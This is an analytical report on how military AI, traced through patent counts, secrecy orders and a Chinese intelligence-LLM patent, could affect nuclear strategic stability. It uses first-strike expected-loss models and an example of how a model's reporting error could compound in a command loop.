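# Military AI in patents, weapons production and command, and its effect on strategic stability

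## What strategic stability means and where AI enters military command

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces and their suppliers use for work that once needed a person's judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in a satellite image, summarising intercepted messages, drafting a plan of attack or scheduling a munitions line. Companies and military institutes are patenting such software, and several armed forces already use some of it. One concern is that it could make nuclear war more likely. Analysts usually discuss this concern using the Cold War concept of strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to build up forces in fear of each other.

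Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build or field weapons because a rival may do so. Both depend heavily on second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate, such as those on submarines and mobile launchers. A government can wait when a warning is ambiguous if it trusts its second-strike force, but doubts about that force give it a reason to fire early and to build more weapons.

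### The origin of the idea

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because the other may be about to shoot out of the same fear.

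Schelling and Morton Halperin applied this idea to policy in their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They started from the premise that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology" (quoted in the essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*). Their remedy was to protect the weapons meant for retaliation. According to the summary in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), superpowers that protect those weapons are less likely to fight a thermonuclear war.

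Later writers tightened the definitions. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, calls a crisis stable when neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. He defines arms-race stability as the absence of any incentive to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a future crisis. He treats the two as one phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened government can fire within minutes, raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days, move existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. Each step may protect the government that takes it but alarm its opponent. China's defence minister Lin Biao raised the alert level of Chinese forces on 18 October 1969 because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Acton's example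 of moving weapons is Nikita Khrushchev, who sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that US planners had studied a first strike the summer before.

### How governments use the term

Governments rarely define strategic stability, and they mean different things by it. Edward Warner, the US defence secretary's representative at the talks on New START (the 2010 US–Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear arms), distinguished three uses of the term, which Acton sets out. In the narrowest, strategic stability means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. In a broader use, it means that there is no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. In the broadest, it means peaceful relations across a region or the world.

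US officials mostly use the term in its narrow sense, though loosely. Acton counted "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in the main text of the 2010 US review of nuclear policy, which never defines them. Moscow once accepted the narrow sense too. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), the two governments promised to seek agreements that would "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and balance offensive against defensive weapons.

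Russia has since used the term more broadly. *Stability by Any Other Name* (McDowell, 2025) compares Russian and American policy documents with the narrow definition. Russia's 2010 Military Doctrine listed "attempts to destabilize the situation in individual states and regions" among the country's main military dangers, in the same phrase as attempts to undermine strategic stability. McDowell thinks this probably refers to the uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. The 2014 doctrine added the hostile use of information technology as a danger to "global and regional stability". McDowell infers that Russian officials were using that phrase in place of "strategic stability", because it appears in passages that had previously used the older term.

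Acton found a debate in China about whether strategic stability applied to relations with the United States, since much of the Chinese literature included balance and symmetry in its definition and the two countries were far from equal. Chinese officials nevertheless use the term broadly. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) covers the expansion of alliances near other states' borders, American missile defence, weapons in space and the stationing of nuclear weapons on allies' territory. It has one sentence on military AI, about the need for further cooperation.

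The disagreement affects which uses of AI bear on strategic stability. Software that mass-produces political propaganda, for example, falls outside the narrow sense of the term but probably inside the Russian one. The narrow sense is more useful for judging a particular piece of software because it concerns things that software can alter: whether weapons survive, what each side believes about the other, and how long leaders have to think.

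### When striking first looks like the smaller loss

Fear of being attacked can make attacking look prudent. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, showed how with a short calculation about the United States and the Soviet Union in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He gave each government two options, to strike or to wait.

Suppose a government expects to lose L1 if it strikes first, because some of the rival's weapons will survive and hit back. It expects to lose L2, a larger amount, if the rival strikes first. It loses nothing if peace holds. Let p be the chance, as this government sees it, that the rival will attack if it waits. Then:

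- expected loss from striking = L1
- expected loss from waiting = p × L2 + (1 − p) × 0 = p × L2

Striking has the smaller expected loss when L1 < p × L2, or p > L1/L2. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk".

With L1 = 80 and L2 = 100, the threshold is 0.8. A government that puts the chance of attack at 0.5 will wait, since its expected loss is 50 if it waits and 80 if it strikes. Suppose it then acquires better sensors and more accurate missiles, so that a first strike would destroy more of the rival's force and weaken the reply. L1 falls to 40 and the threshold to 0.4. If the government still puts the chance of attack at 0.5, it now expects to lose less by striking (40) than by waiting (50), although nobody's intentions have changed. The rival can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack and therefore more reason to launch one.

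Ellsberg's full formula also includes what a government expects to lose without nuclear war. If that loss is 20, perhaps through defeat in a smaller conflict or an uprising at home, the formula subtracts 20 from both L1 and L2. The thresholds in the two examples then drop to 0.75 and 0.25. A government that expects heavy losses even without nuclear war is therefore easier to frighten into war.

Ellsberg also used the method to show how a new weapon can backfire, using a proposal to place American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet first strike could destroy most of them, so they would add only a little to Soviet losses if the Soviet Union struck first, but a great deal if the United States did. With invented numbers, if L1 for the Soviet Union rose from 80 to 82 and L2 from 100 to 130, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.8 to about 0.63. Ellsberg preferred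 submarines, hardened silos and mobile missiles, which raise the attacker's losses without much improving their owner's ability to strike first. As L1 approaches L2, the threshold approaches 1, and even a government certain of being attacked gains almost nothing by striking first.

In Schelling's own model, fear makes no difference to either side's choice until the chance of an attack through error or irrationality reaches 0.5, and beyond that both sides attack for certain. He valued peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being surprised at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. He then gave each side a known, fixed chance of attacking when it should not. If that chance is 0.2 for both, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4 (as long as the other side also chooses to wait), so both wait. If it is 0.8 for both, choosing to wait is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1,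 so both attack.

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) applied the same comparison, between how a side would fare by striking and by waiting, to the American and Soviet forces of their day and found no undue instability. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might harm it, because the types of weapons and how each side bases them matter more than totals.

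### What the calculation leaves out

The formula takes p as given, but in a crisis leaders have to estimate it from incomplete reports, some of which may be false alarms, and they may have only minutes. The formula also treats a government as a single, calculating decision-maker. Ellsberg listed impulsive behaviour, poor coordination and unauthorised acts by subordinates among the ways deterrence could fail even when waiting was the better choice under the formula. Acton adds emotion, bad advice and misperception. He also doubts that an all-out first strike is the most likely danger. A frightened government might instead use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down, an option that the two-choice model does not include.

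The formula also leaves out time, because it describes a single decision. A RAND study instead treated first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody attacks over a long period, such as the next hundred years. If the risk of an attack is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over a century is about 63 per cent.

Some critics reject the whole approach. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, there is little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or arms races, driven by military considerations alone, have been the main causes of modern wars. Most historians now trace the outbreak of war in 1914 to deliberate political choices, whereas Schelling's generation blamed mobilisation timetables that ran out of control. Yost (2011) likewise argues that proponents of stability models overestimated how much the models helped to keep the peace. Acton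 replies that nobody claimed weapons cause wars by themselves, and that if relations collapse for whatever reason, it is still better that no government feels pushed to fire first. The reply is a good one, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the formula, since a fall in L1 makes a bad crisis more dangerous without showing much about whether the crisis will happen.

Governments also sometimes want risk. In July 1961, during the confrontation over Berlin, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo proposing that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to frighten Soviet leaders rather than win battles. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, warned that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first might then use twelve, until one of them decided to take the advantage of a full first strike. A state that uses risk to coerce its opponents may not welcome everything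 that makes a crisis calmer.

### From sensor to order

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct forces. Nuclear command and control is the equivalent system for nuclear weapons, and includes early warning, communications and the authority to launch. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, reduced command to a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that both the US military and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, are experimenting with AI to run the loop faster and better.

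In the observation step, a satellite might photograph a road outside a missile base, and detection software might mark one shape as a probable missile launcher. In the orientation step, other software matches the shape with radio intercepts, older photographs and news reports from the area, and a large language model (an AI model trained on large amounts of text, which can summarise and draft) may condense these findings into a paragraph. The output is now a claim that a missile brigade is leaving its base. The claim may mislead even if every detection was right, because brigades also leave their bases for exercises.

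Software can then rank the commander's options: keep watching, move forces out of danger or strike. The commander picks one, and the order goes out to a unit. In this last step, AI may choose the communications route, coordinate a group of drones or guide a weapon. The next photograph shows the effect, and the loop begins again.

Published PLA requests for AI products cover each of these steps. Probasco and colleagues describe requests for one system to correlate intelligence from many sources by target location, another to predict how certain types of events will unfold, and a third to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has its own version of the loop, "sense, make sense, act", in a programme to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air and beyond. Fujimoto and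 Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, place AI mainly in the "make sense" step. They note that one of the programme's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. Software that an armed force buys for conventional war could therefore affect what nuclear commanders see.

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person keeps the formal decision. The software only recommends if an order waits for the person's approval, and it decides if the order goes out when the person does nothing. Even when approval is required, the person may have little control in practice. An officer with ten seconds and no view of the original photograph can approve a strike but can hardly judge it, and no officer can choose an option that the software left off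 the list. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees these systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. If so, the officers who rely on the software most may be those least able to challenge it.

### Patents and the stages from invention to use

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in one country or region for a limited period, usually twenty years from filing. A patent application is a request for that right, and a grant is the patent office's approval, normally given after it examines whether the invention is new, not obvious and capable of practical use. The applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, but generally doesn't have to build it. Examiners don't check whether it would hold up in combat. Neither an application nor a grant shows that anyone uses the invention.

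Testing follows invention, and the evidence for it is a trial, with results if the developer publishes them. Contracts and budget lines are evidence of purchase, while training, standing procedures and units that depend on the system day to day are evidence of routine use. Many inventions stop at one of these stages, and armed forces also buy and use software that nobody patented. A published request for proposals shows only that a buyer wants something, not that it has bought it. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. Most of those they reviewed for command, intelligence and targeting had relatively small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and they found none for a major weapons system. They interpret this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and prototyping.

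### Four questions about any military use of AI

Military uses of AI can lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. Software that sorts reports faster may give a president more minutes to think, while software that speeds up a rival's attack leaves fewer. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted nuclear forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when a warning comes in, and the same standard suits the software that issues the warnings.

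AI that helped to find hidden submarines or mobile launchers would endanger forces meant to survive a first strike, lowering L1 in the calculation. Belief in such a capability matters as much as its performance. Acton points out that fears for the safety of a nuclear force can cause anxiety about a pre-emptive strike whether or not they are technically justified.

AI may affect p, a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack, by changing how rivals interpret each other. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA is seeking systems that process large volumes of public information for strategic decisions, and they argue that the United States must rethink how it sends signals in a crisis. An AI system may now summarize a diplomat's carefully worded statement before the foreign leader it was meant for sees it.

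Acton's definition of arms-race stability covers only nuclear forces. This report extends the idea to software by asking whether governments have reasons to build and field AI with less testing. The mechanism is similar because a government that believes its rival is ahead may cut trials short to catch up, a choice that formal models of technology races also describe. Faulty software could then reach commanders before anyone has learned how it fails.

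## What patent counts show about military AI and what they leave out

Counts of military AI patents depend heavily on which patents researchers choose to include, because patent offices have no category for military AI. The totals are still an appealing way to judge whether a rival is ahead, since most patents are public and anyone can count them.

### How researchers find military AI patents

Whether a count of military AI patents includes software with both civilian and military uses can depend on how the researcher searches. For example, a company that sells software to both hospitals and armies might apply to patent a program that reads field reports, works out who is short of supplies and ranks the routes for reaching them.

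A search by applicant finds a company's patents only if the company is on the researcher's list of arms makers. *FedInvent DOD 2025 Analysis*, a newsletter on inventions funded by US taxpayers, used a trade paper's list of the 100 largest defence contractors and added firms that work only for the Pentagon. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy* (Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, 2022) used a similar list from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and added companies that earn more than half their revenue from arms. A young software firm with a few military customers is on neither list.

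Sorting applicants by industry is no better at identifying military AI patents. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents granted worldwide between 2010 and 2023, places only 153 applicants, with 1,417 patents, under "public administration and defence". It classifies Beijing Aerospace University, better known as Beihang, under education, although the university has close ties to China's arms industry and alone holds 1,887 AI patents.

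Researchers can instead use the codes that patent offices assign to each invention by technical field. G06N covers computing methods such as neural networks, F41 covers weapons and F42 covers ammunition. A search for patents with both an AI code and a weapons code would miss the supply program, which isn't a weapon. It would also miss much of the software for intelligence work, because image recognition and language processing have their own codes outside G06N. *Owning the Intelligence* adds that codes lag behind new technology and that offices apply them inconsistently.

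A keyword search would find a military AI program if its patent application mentions a battlefield, but could miss it if the company describes it as a logistics tool and never mentions an army. Other keywords return too many unrelated patents. "Target" appears in patents for all sorts of software, where it means whatever object the program is designed to find.

The newest method is to train software on patents that people have already labelled. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, tested the classifier that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) uses for AI in general. They estimated that 40.5 per cent of the patents it labels as AI really are AI (its precision) and that it finds 37.5 per cent of real AI patents (its recall). Its accuracy was still about 87 per cent, because most patents have nothing to do with AI and are easy to reject.

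Fang and colleagues then took a language model already trained on patent text and trained it further on 80 per cent of the USPTO's labelled examples. When tested on the rest, it reached a precision of 97.0 per cent and a recall of 91.3 per cent. Those examples came from sets that USPTO researchers had chosen as AI or not AI, so the model may be less accurate on borderline patents.

A classifier for military AI would face a worse problem, because such patents are rare. Take an invented case in which 1,000 patents out of a million concern military AI. A classifier that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags just 1 per cent of the others would produce:

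- correct labels: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- false labels: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- precision: 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8 per cent

Only about one in twelve of the patents on the resulting list would belong there, and someone would have to read them all to find the ones that do.

### Why the country totals disagree

The published comparisons between China and the United States cover AI in general, and even these are far apart.

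| Source | What it counts | China | United States | China per US patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Grants by each country's patent office, 2010–2023 | 651,629 | 659,504 | 0.99 |
| Fang and colleagues | Grants by each country's patent office, 2023 only | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| *Owning the Intelligence* | Grants by applicant's country, 2010–2023 | 220,463 | 80,371 | 2.7 |

In Fang and colleagues' data, the United States and China are level in patents granted over fourteen years because the United States led early and China overtook it in annual grants in 2020. A writer could therefore use the same data to claim parity by quoting the full period or a Chinese lead by quoting only 2023.

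*Owning the Intelligence* covers the same fourteen years and finds almost three Chinese patents for each American one. Part of the difference comes from how each source assigns patents to countries. When the South Korean company Samsung obtains a patent from the USPTO, Fang and colleagues count it under the United States, while *Owning the Intelligence* counts it under South Korea. South Korea ranks third in *Owning the Intelligence* with 38,054 patents, ahead of Japan with 36,436. The whole European Union has 16,689, of which Germany accounts for 42 per cent.

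The definition of AI matters at least as much. *Owning the Intelligence* traces roughly 414,000 AI patents worldwide to an applicant, using a dataset that Stanford University's AI Index team built from keywords and classification codes. Fang and colleagues' classifier finds more AI patents than that at the USPTO alone.

The sources also disagree about how much each country concentrates on AI. Fang and colleagues find that AI made up 20.5 per cent of Chinese patent grants in 2023 and 21.2 per cent of American ones, while *Owning the Intelligence* gives shares of about 2 per cent for China and 9 per cent for the United States. *Owning the Intelligence* calculates China's share from a total of 14.7 million patents, whereas Fang and colleagues start from 5.4 million and include only "invention" patents, which are fully examined. The larger total probably includes utility models, a cheaper right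 that China grants with much lighter checks.

None of these figures isolates military AI, and all of them stop in 2023. Patent offices usually take a year or more to grant a patent, so most of the inventions counted date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Citations as a measure of influence

A patent normally cites earlier patents that bear on the same invention, and researchers use these citations to estimate which inventions others build on. *Owning the Intelligence* finds that China has more AI patents than the United States but that American patents have far more influence by this measure.

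Fang and colleagues adjust for the size of each group, since a large group will attract many citations by chance. For citations from group A to group B, their measure is:

R(A→B) = (share of A's outside citations that go to B) / (B's share of all patents outside A)

If American AI patents made up 10 per cent of the patents outside group A but received 30 per cent of group A's citations to those patents, R would be 3. If group A cited outside patents at random, R would be 1. From this kind of evidence, the study concludes that Chinese AI inventors draw more on recent American work than Americans do on Chinese work. American inventors cite Chinese patents more heavily outside the core fields of AI.

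The same measure also provided a check on the classifier, which was trained only on American patents. Chinese patents that it labelled as AI cited American AI patents much more than other Chinese patents did. This is reassuring, but it can't show whether the classifier misses Chinese AI patents that build mainly on Chinese work.

A lead in citations is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Older patents have had longer to collect citations, which favours the country that started first. Inventors in both countries cite their compatriots heavily, and *Owning the Intelligence* suggests language barriers and familiarity as reasons. They do this even though the two countries' AI patents cover similar fields. The paper scores the overlap between their portfolios at 0.78, where 1 means an identical mix of fields, against an average of 0.34 for all pairs of countries. Citations miss cases where a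 military engineer uses an idea from a foreign patent without citing it.

### Whether civilian AI reaches weapons makers

Citations can also help trace how ideas move between civilian and military work. Writers on the defence industry had suggested AI would pass easily from civilian companies to arms makers, because it is intangible and commercial firms do most of the research. Schmid, Riebe and Reuter tested this with patents from European Union countries dated January 2008 to June 2018, before the present generation of AI models.

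The study treated patents with the code G06N as civilian AI and those with F41 or F42 as military. Its search returned 5,365 patents, of which only 724 cited another patent. Those 724 contained 2,438 citations, of which 1,890 came from weapons patents, 524 came from AI patents and 24 were of unknown origin. No citation linked an AI patent to a weapons patent in either direction.

The researchers then looked at German patents by company. Among the AI patents, one defence company cited another only once (Airbus citing Lockheed Martin), and civilian companies cited defence companies three times. Arms makers mostly cited themselves or each other. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest, cited 231 of its own patents. The company data also showed how much the method matters, because 72 of the links between weapons patents involved companies that usually make civilian goods.

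The result is evidence against the idea that arms makers were building directly on patented civilian AI in those years. It is much weaker evidence about whether they were using civilian AI at all. A citation is a legal record of related inventions, and an engineer who downloads a free image-recognition model or copies a method from a conference paper has no patent to cite. The study also had to exclude the 87 per cent of patents that cited nothing. It counted only patents for weapons and ammunition as military, which left out most software for planning, logistics and intelligence.

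Schmid and colleagues read 13 documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute with civilian and military divisions, and found signs of another route, in which knowledge passes between divisions of one organisation without any patent. The military documents put more weight on robustness and accuracy, while the civilian ones put more on explainability, meaning that people can follow how the software reached its result. Thirteen documents from one institute can't represent a whole field, as Schmid and colleagues acknowledge. If the pattern were general, it would be a worry for command software, because an officer who must approve a recommendation needs an explanation of it.

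### Patents that the Pentagon paid for

Recipients of American government research money are supposed to declare it in their patents, so researchers can also count patents by funding source. FedInvent found 1,820 patents granted in 2025 for inventions the Pentagon helped fund. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded 308 of them, and the National Security Agency funded 38.

These patents cover every field of technology. Some are not military in the ordinary sense, such as several medical inventions that the Army's medical research command funded. Others are clearly for combat, such as a container for mortar propellant charges from engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. Defence contractors received only 227 of the patents, about one in eight, and Harvard University received 56.

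The funding records are also incomplete. Only 179 of the 308 DARPA patents carried a DARPA contract number, because DARPA often sends its money through other parts of the Pentagon. A search for those numbers would have missed 42 per cent of the patents. FedInvent also linked 51 patents to Pentagon contracts that the companies had not properly declared. All ten of the largest contractors were among the owners, and RTX, which makes missiles and jet engines, had the most. Some patents named their sponsor only as a "classified agency".

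A larger gap is software that companies write with their own money and then sell to the Pentagon. A search by funding will not find it, even if an armed force relies on it heavily.

### Secrecy orders and trade secrets

The American government can also prevent a patent from being published at all. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies review applications in sensitive fields. A declassified 2009 list of those fields includes computers, methods of locating objects, and weapons and fire control. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the USPTO must issue a secrecy order.

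The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The first restricts exports but lets the applicant file in certain friendly countries. The second requires the applicant to handle the application like any other classified material. The third is a general order that covers all other cases, including orders from agencies outside the Pentagon. While an order is in force, examiners can work on the application until it is ready for approval, but the office does not publish it or grant the patent. Each order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely.

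The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the USPTO's yearly totals for secrecy orders. At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier. New orders rose much faster, from 45 in 2020 to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. The Navy asked for 168 of the 2024 orders and the Air Force for 113. New orders covering classified material rose from 8 to 94 in one year.

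The figures include no reason for the jump and no breakdown by technology, so nobody outside government can tell how many of the orders concern AI. The USPTO's director reported about 475,000 new applications for fiscal 2025, 2 per cent more than the year before (Squires, 2026). On that basis, only about one application in 1,300 received a new order in 2024.

That ratio understates the problem for anyone studying military technology, because secrecy orders fall on the inventions that matter most to them. A better, though still rough, comparison is that the government issued about one new secrecy order in 2024 for every five of the 1,820 Pentagon-funded patents of 2025. Inventions don't necessarily enter the patent record after their orders are lifted, either. The Federation of American Scientists asked the USPTO whether any invention released from secrecy in 2018 had later received a patent,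 and the office had no record of one.

Inventors have trouble predicting which inventions will be placed under a secrecy order. A law-journal article, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), proposes giving them more notice of which kinds of invention face the greatest risk. A German patent information centre told Schmid and colleagues that applicants in Germany can also file classified patents.

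Most hidden software probably needs no secrecy order, because its owner never applies for a patent. A company can keep its code, training data and test results as trade secrets and sell access to the finished system. Armed forces can classify their own software. A published patent on an AI system usually describes a method rather than the trained model, and two systems built on the same method can perform very differently if one was trained on better data.

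### Early warning or paperwork

Patents can plausibly give early warning of military plans. Patent offices normally publish an application about eighteen months after filing, sometimes before any product exists, and applications contain more technical detail than most procurement notices. If a military institute applies to patent software that assigns weapons to targets, outsiders learn that its engineers have worked on the problem and roughly how they approached it.

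Sceptics reply that applicants file for reasons that have little to do with military plans. If a local government pays for each patent, or a university counts patents when it promotes staff, filings will rise whether or not anybody needs the inventions. Companies also file to block competitors or impress investors.

The data partly support the sceptics. Universities and other educational bodies are 3 per cent of AI patent applicants in *Owning the Intelligence*, but they hold 18 per cent of the patents. In Europe their share is below 3 per cent. Six of the twenty largest holders are universities, all of them Chinese. Differences this large are probably due in part to what each country's universities reward. Companies' patenting habits also distort the ranking. IBM comes first with 9,138 AI patents, nearly three times Google's total. OpenAI, which *Owning the Intelligence* names as a main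 competitor of Google and Amazon, is not in the top twenty.

Still, there is evidence that the Chinese patents have value. Fang and colleagues found that private companies in China cite patents from universities and state bodies more often than those from other private companies, which suggests that the work is of some use to industry. They also found that stock markets value AI patents above other patents in both countries, but this finding covers only companies with traded shares, not universities or military institutes.

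Military intent is hard to infer from commercial value. For example, Chinese patents on computer vision rose sharply from 2022. Fang and colleagues suggest industrial demand, investment or government support as possible causes, and mention surveillance, self-driving vehicles and factories. Software that recognises objects on a road might also help to find a missile launcher, and the rise in patents doesn't show which use the applicants had in mind.

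Secrecy also weakens the case for using patents as an early warning. If governments withhold the inventions they consider most sensitive, published military patents are mostly those their owners were willing to let rivals read. A published filing is still useful evidence about the organisation that made it, especially if that organisation is also buying equipment or running trials for the same purpose. A national total is much weaker evidence, because it mixes military work with civilian work and leaves out secret inventions.

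Patent totals can still influence how rivals judge each other. An American official who sees only the 2023 grants might conclude that China is ahead by nearly four to one and that the Pentagon has no time for lengthy trials, while a Chinese official who looks at citations might conclude that China is falling behind. Both would then have a reason to hurry, even though neither figure shows what the other side's armed forces can do.

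## Chinese patents on language models for intelligence and command

In Chinese patent CN119475217A, the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China proposes to train a language model on secret and public information to help intelligence analysts and commanders. The academy belongs to NORINCO, a large state-owned arms maker. Haver (2025) translates and summarises the main parts of the patent in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future.

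The academy filed the application in October 2024, and China's patent office granted the patent in May 2025. Haver dates the filing to December 2024 in her summary, but to October in her main text and 24 October in her citation of the patent record.

### Data and training

The academy would draw on five types of intelligence. Open-source intelligence comes from public material such as news reports and social media, and human intelligence from spies and other contacts. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications, geospatial intelligence from maps and satellite images, and technical intelligence from studying foreign weapons. The patent proposes two ways of organising each type. For human intelligence, one maps the relationships between agents and their contacts, and the other records events such as meetings. For technical intelligence, engineers would build a library of weapon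 characteristics and look for weapons with a common technical origin.

The academy would build nine datasets from this material. Haver names five, covering intelligence in mixed forms such as text and images, intelligence reports, command and communications, the information forces need in combat, and guidelines on tactics and strategy.

The engineers would then use the nine collections to make two more. One holds examples for training the model, which military specialists would filter, check and add to. The other, an "intelligence vector dataset", holds the latest intelligence and helps to supply the model's input. In systems of this kind, software usually turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the software turns it into numbers too, finds the passages with the closest lists and gives them to the model.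 The model can therefore use reports written after its training ended.

The academy doesn't propose to train a model from scratch. It would start with a military model built on ChatGLM, a family of open models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and fine-tune it, which means giving it further training on examples of the work it is meant to do. The patent calls for "parameter-efficient" fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small share of the numbers that make up a model. One common version, low-rank adaptation, leaves a large table of numbers W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

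- adapted table = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that Chinese researchers have used this method to adapt Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. The method lets institutes build specialised models even if they cannot afford to train a large model themselves.

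### Prompts for analysts and commanders

The patent also includes templates for users' prompts to the model. Each template has five parts: a role, an instruction, context, the input data and a description of the output. In the template for finding information, the role might be an open-source analyst, the instruction might be to extract everything about a certain region, and the output might be a report with sources, times and places attached.

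The roles in the template for using intelligence include military commander and policymaker, and the template instructs the model to draw up strategies, plans and actions in response to the analysis. Its inputs include the output of early warning systems. The template doesn't specify which systems, and Haver reports nothing in the patent about nuclear weapons. Another template would help a commander making real-time decisions to plan the next operation for each possible outcome of a battle.

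According to the academy, the model could support all six stages of intelligence work: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. It would help staff to research new subjects, translate and sort what they collect, and identify the time, place and type of enemy operations. It would point out gaps in the information, write assessments of the enemy's capabilities and feed the results into decision-support systems. It would then check whether the intelligence was accurate. This range of tasks is a concern because a model that sorts the evidence, writes the report and then checks it can carry one mistake through every stage.

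### How an error could reach a commander

According to the patent, the model can identify types of enemy operation, which comes close to estimating what an enemy intends. (The "intentions" in its title seem to be mainly those of the commanders who use the system.) Suppose a rival holds its yearly landing exercise during a tense month. Radio traffic near a port rises, satellite images show trucks beside the ships, and a local newspaper prints an appeal for blood donors.

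An analyst asks the system for signs that the rival is preparing a landing. The software searches for passages that resemble the question and finds these three. It misses a notice to fishermen that announced the exercise weeks earlier, because the notice was worded differently. The model then writes that the rival is preparing to invade, although every fact it cites is also consistent with an exercise. The commander's staff paste the report into the planning template, and the model recommends putting missile units on alert.

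The evaluation stage might not catch the mistake. Two independent reviewers who each miss one error in ten will both miss only one in a hundred. If the same model writes and reviews the report using the same documents, it may miss the same errors both times, so the review would add little.

The error could also grow. If the live collection takes in the model's own reports, the next search may return the invasion claim as fresh evidence. Say the commander first puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks such a report is three times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. The effect depends on how many separate reports the commander believes there are:

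- one report: odds = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a chance of 25 per cent
- the same report, mistaken for three: odds = 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, a chance of 75 per cent

In Ellsberg's calculation, a government with a threshold of 40 per cent would wait in the first case and strike in the second, on the same evidence.

An analyst who opened the original documents would have a good chance of stopping this, and engineers could label the model's reports so that later searches exclude them. Haver describes specialists checking the training examples, but mentions no checks on the live collection. She also sees a risk in the training material, because developers may favour models that conform to Communist Party ideology. Such models could reinforce the reported tendency of China's intelligence services to assume the worst of foreigners.

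### Warnings from Chinese military researchers

PLA researchers have pointed out several of these dangers. In *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* (2024), Sun Yazhou and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, conclude that tools like ChatGPT could greatly improve the intelligence available to commanders, but that the tools' limitations could lead to catastrophe. An article in the PLA's official newspaper in August 2024 argued that large models can't replace up-to-date intelligence because they can retrieve only what was in their training data. The ordnance academy's live collection partly answers that objection, but a model can still misread a current document.

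In 2023, another group at the Academy of Military Science warned that foreign competitors could use AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. Haver reports that the group recommended introducing the technology gradually, evaluating it afterwards and developing ways to trace the sources of its output. This is evidence that Chinese military researchers consider the risks, though journal articles don't show what tests the PLA requires before it uses a system.

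Researchers from the academy and two civilian universities found in 2024 that existing language models were unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence because they tend to "hallucinate", or state false things as fact. So they trained a version of Meta's Llama 13B, called ChatBIT, on about 100,000 dialogue records from the internet. It outscored Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, by 2.4 points on a measure called BLEU and by 3.2 points on one called ROUGE-1. Cheung concludes that ChatBIT appears to be powerful.

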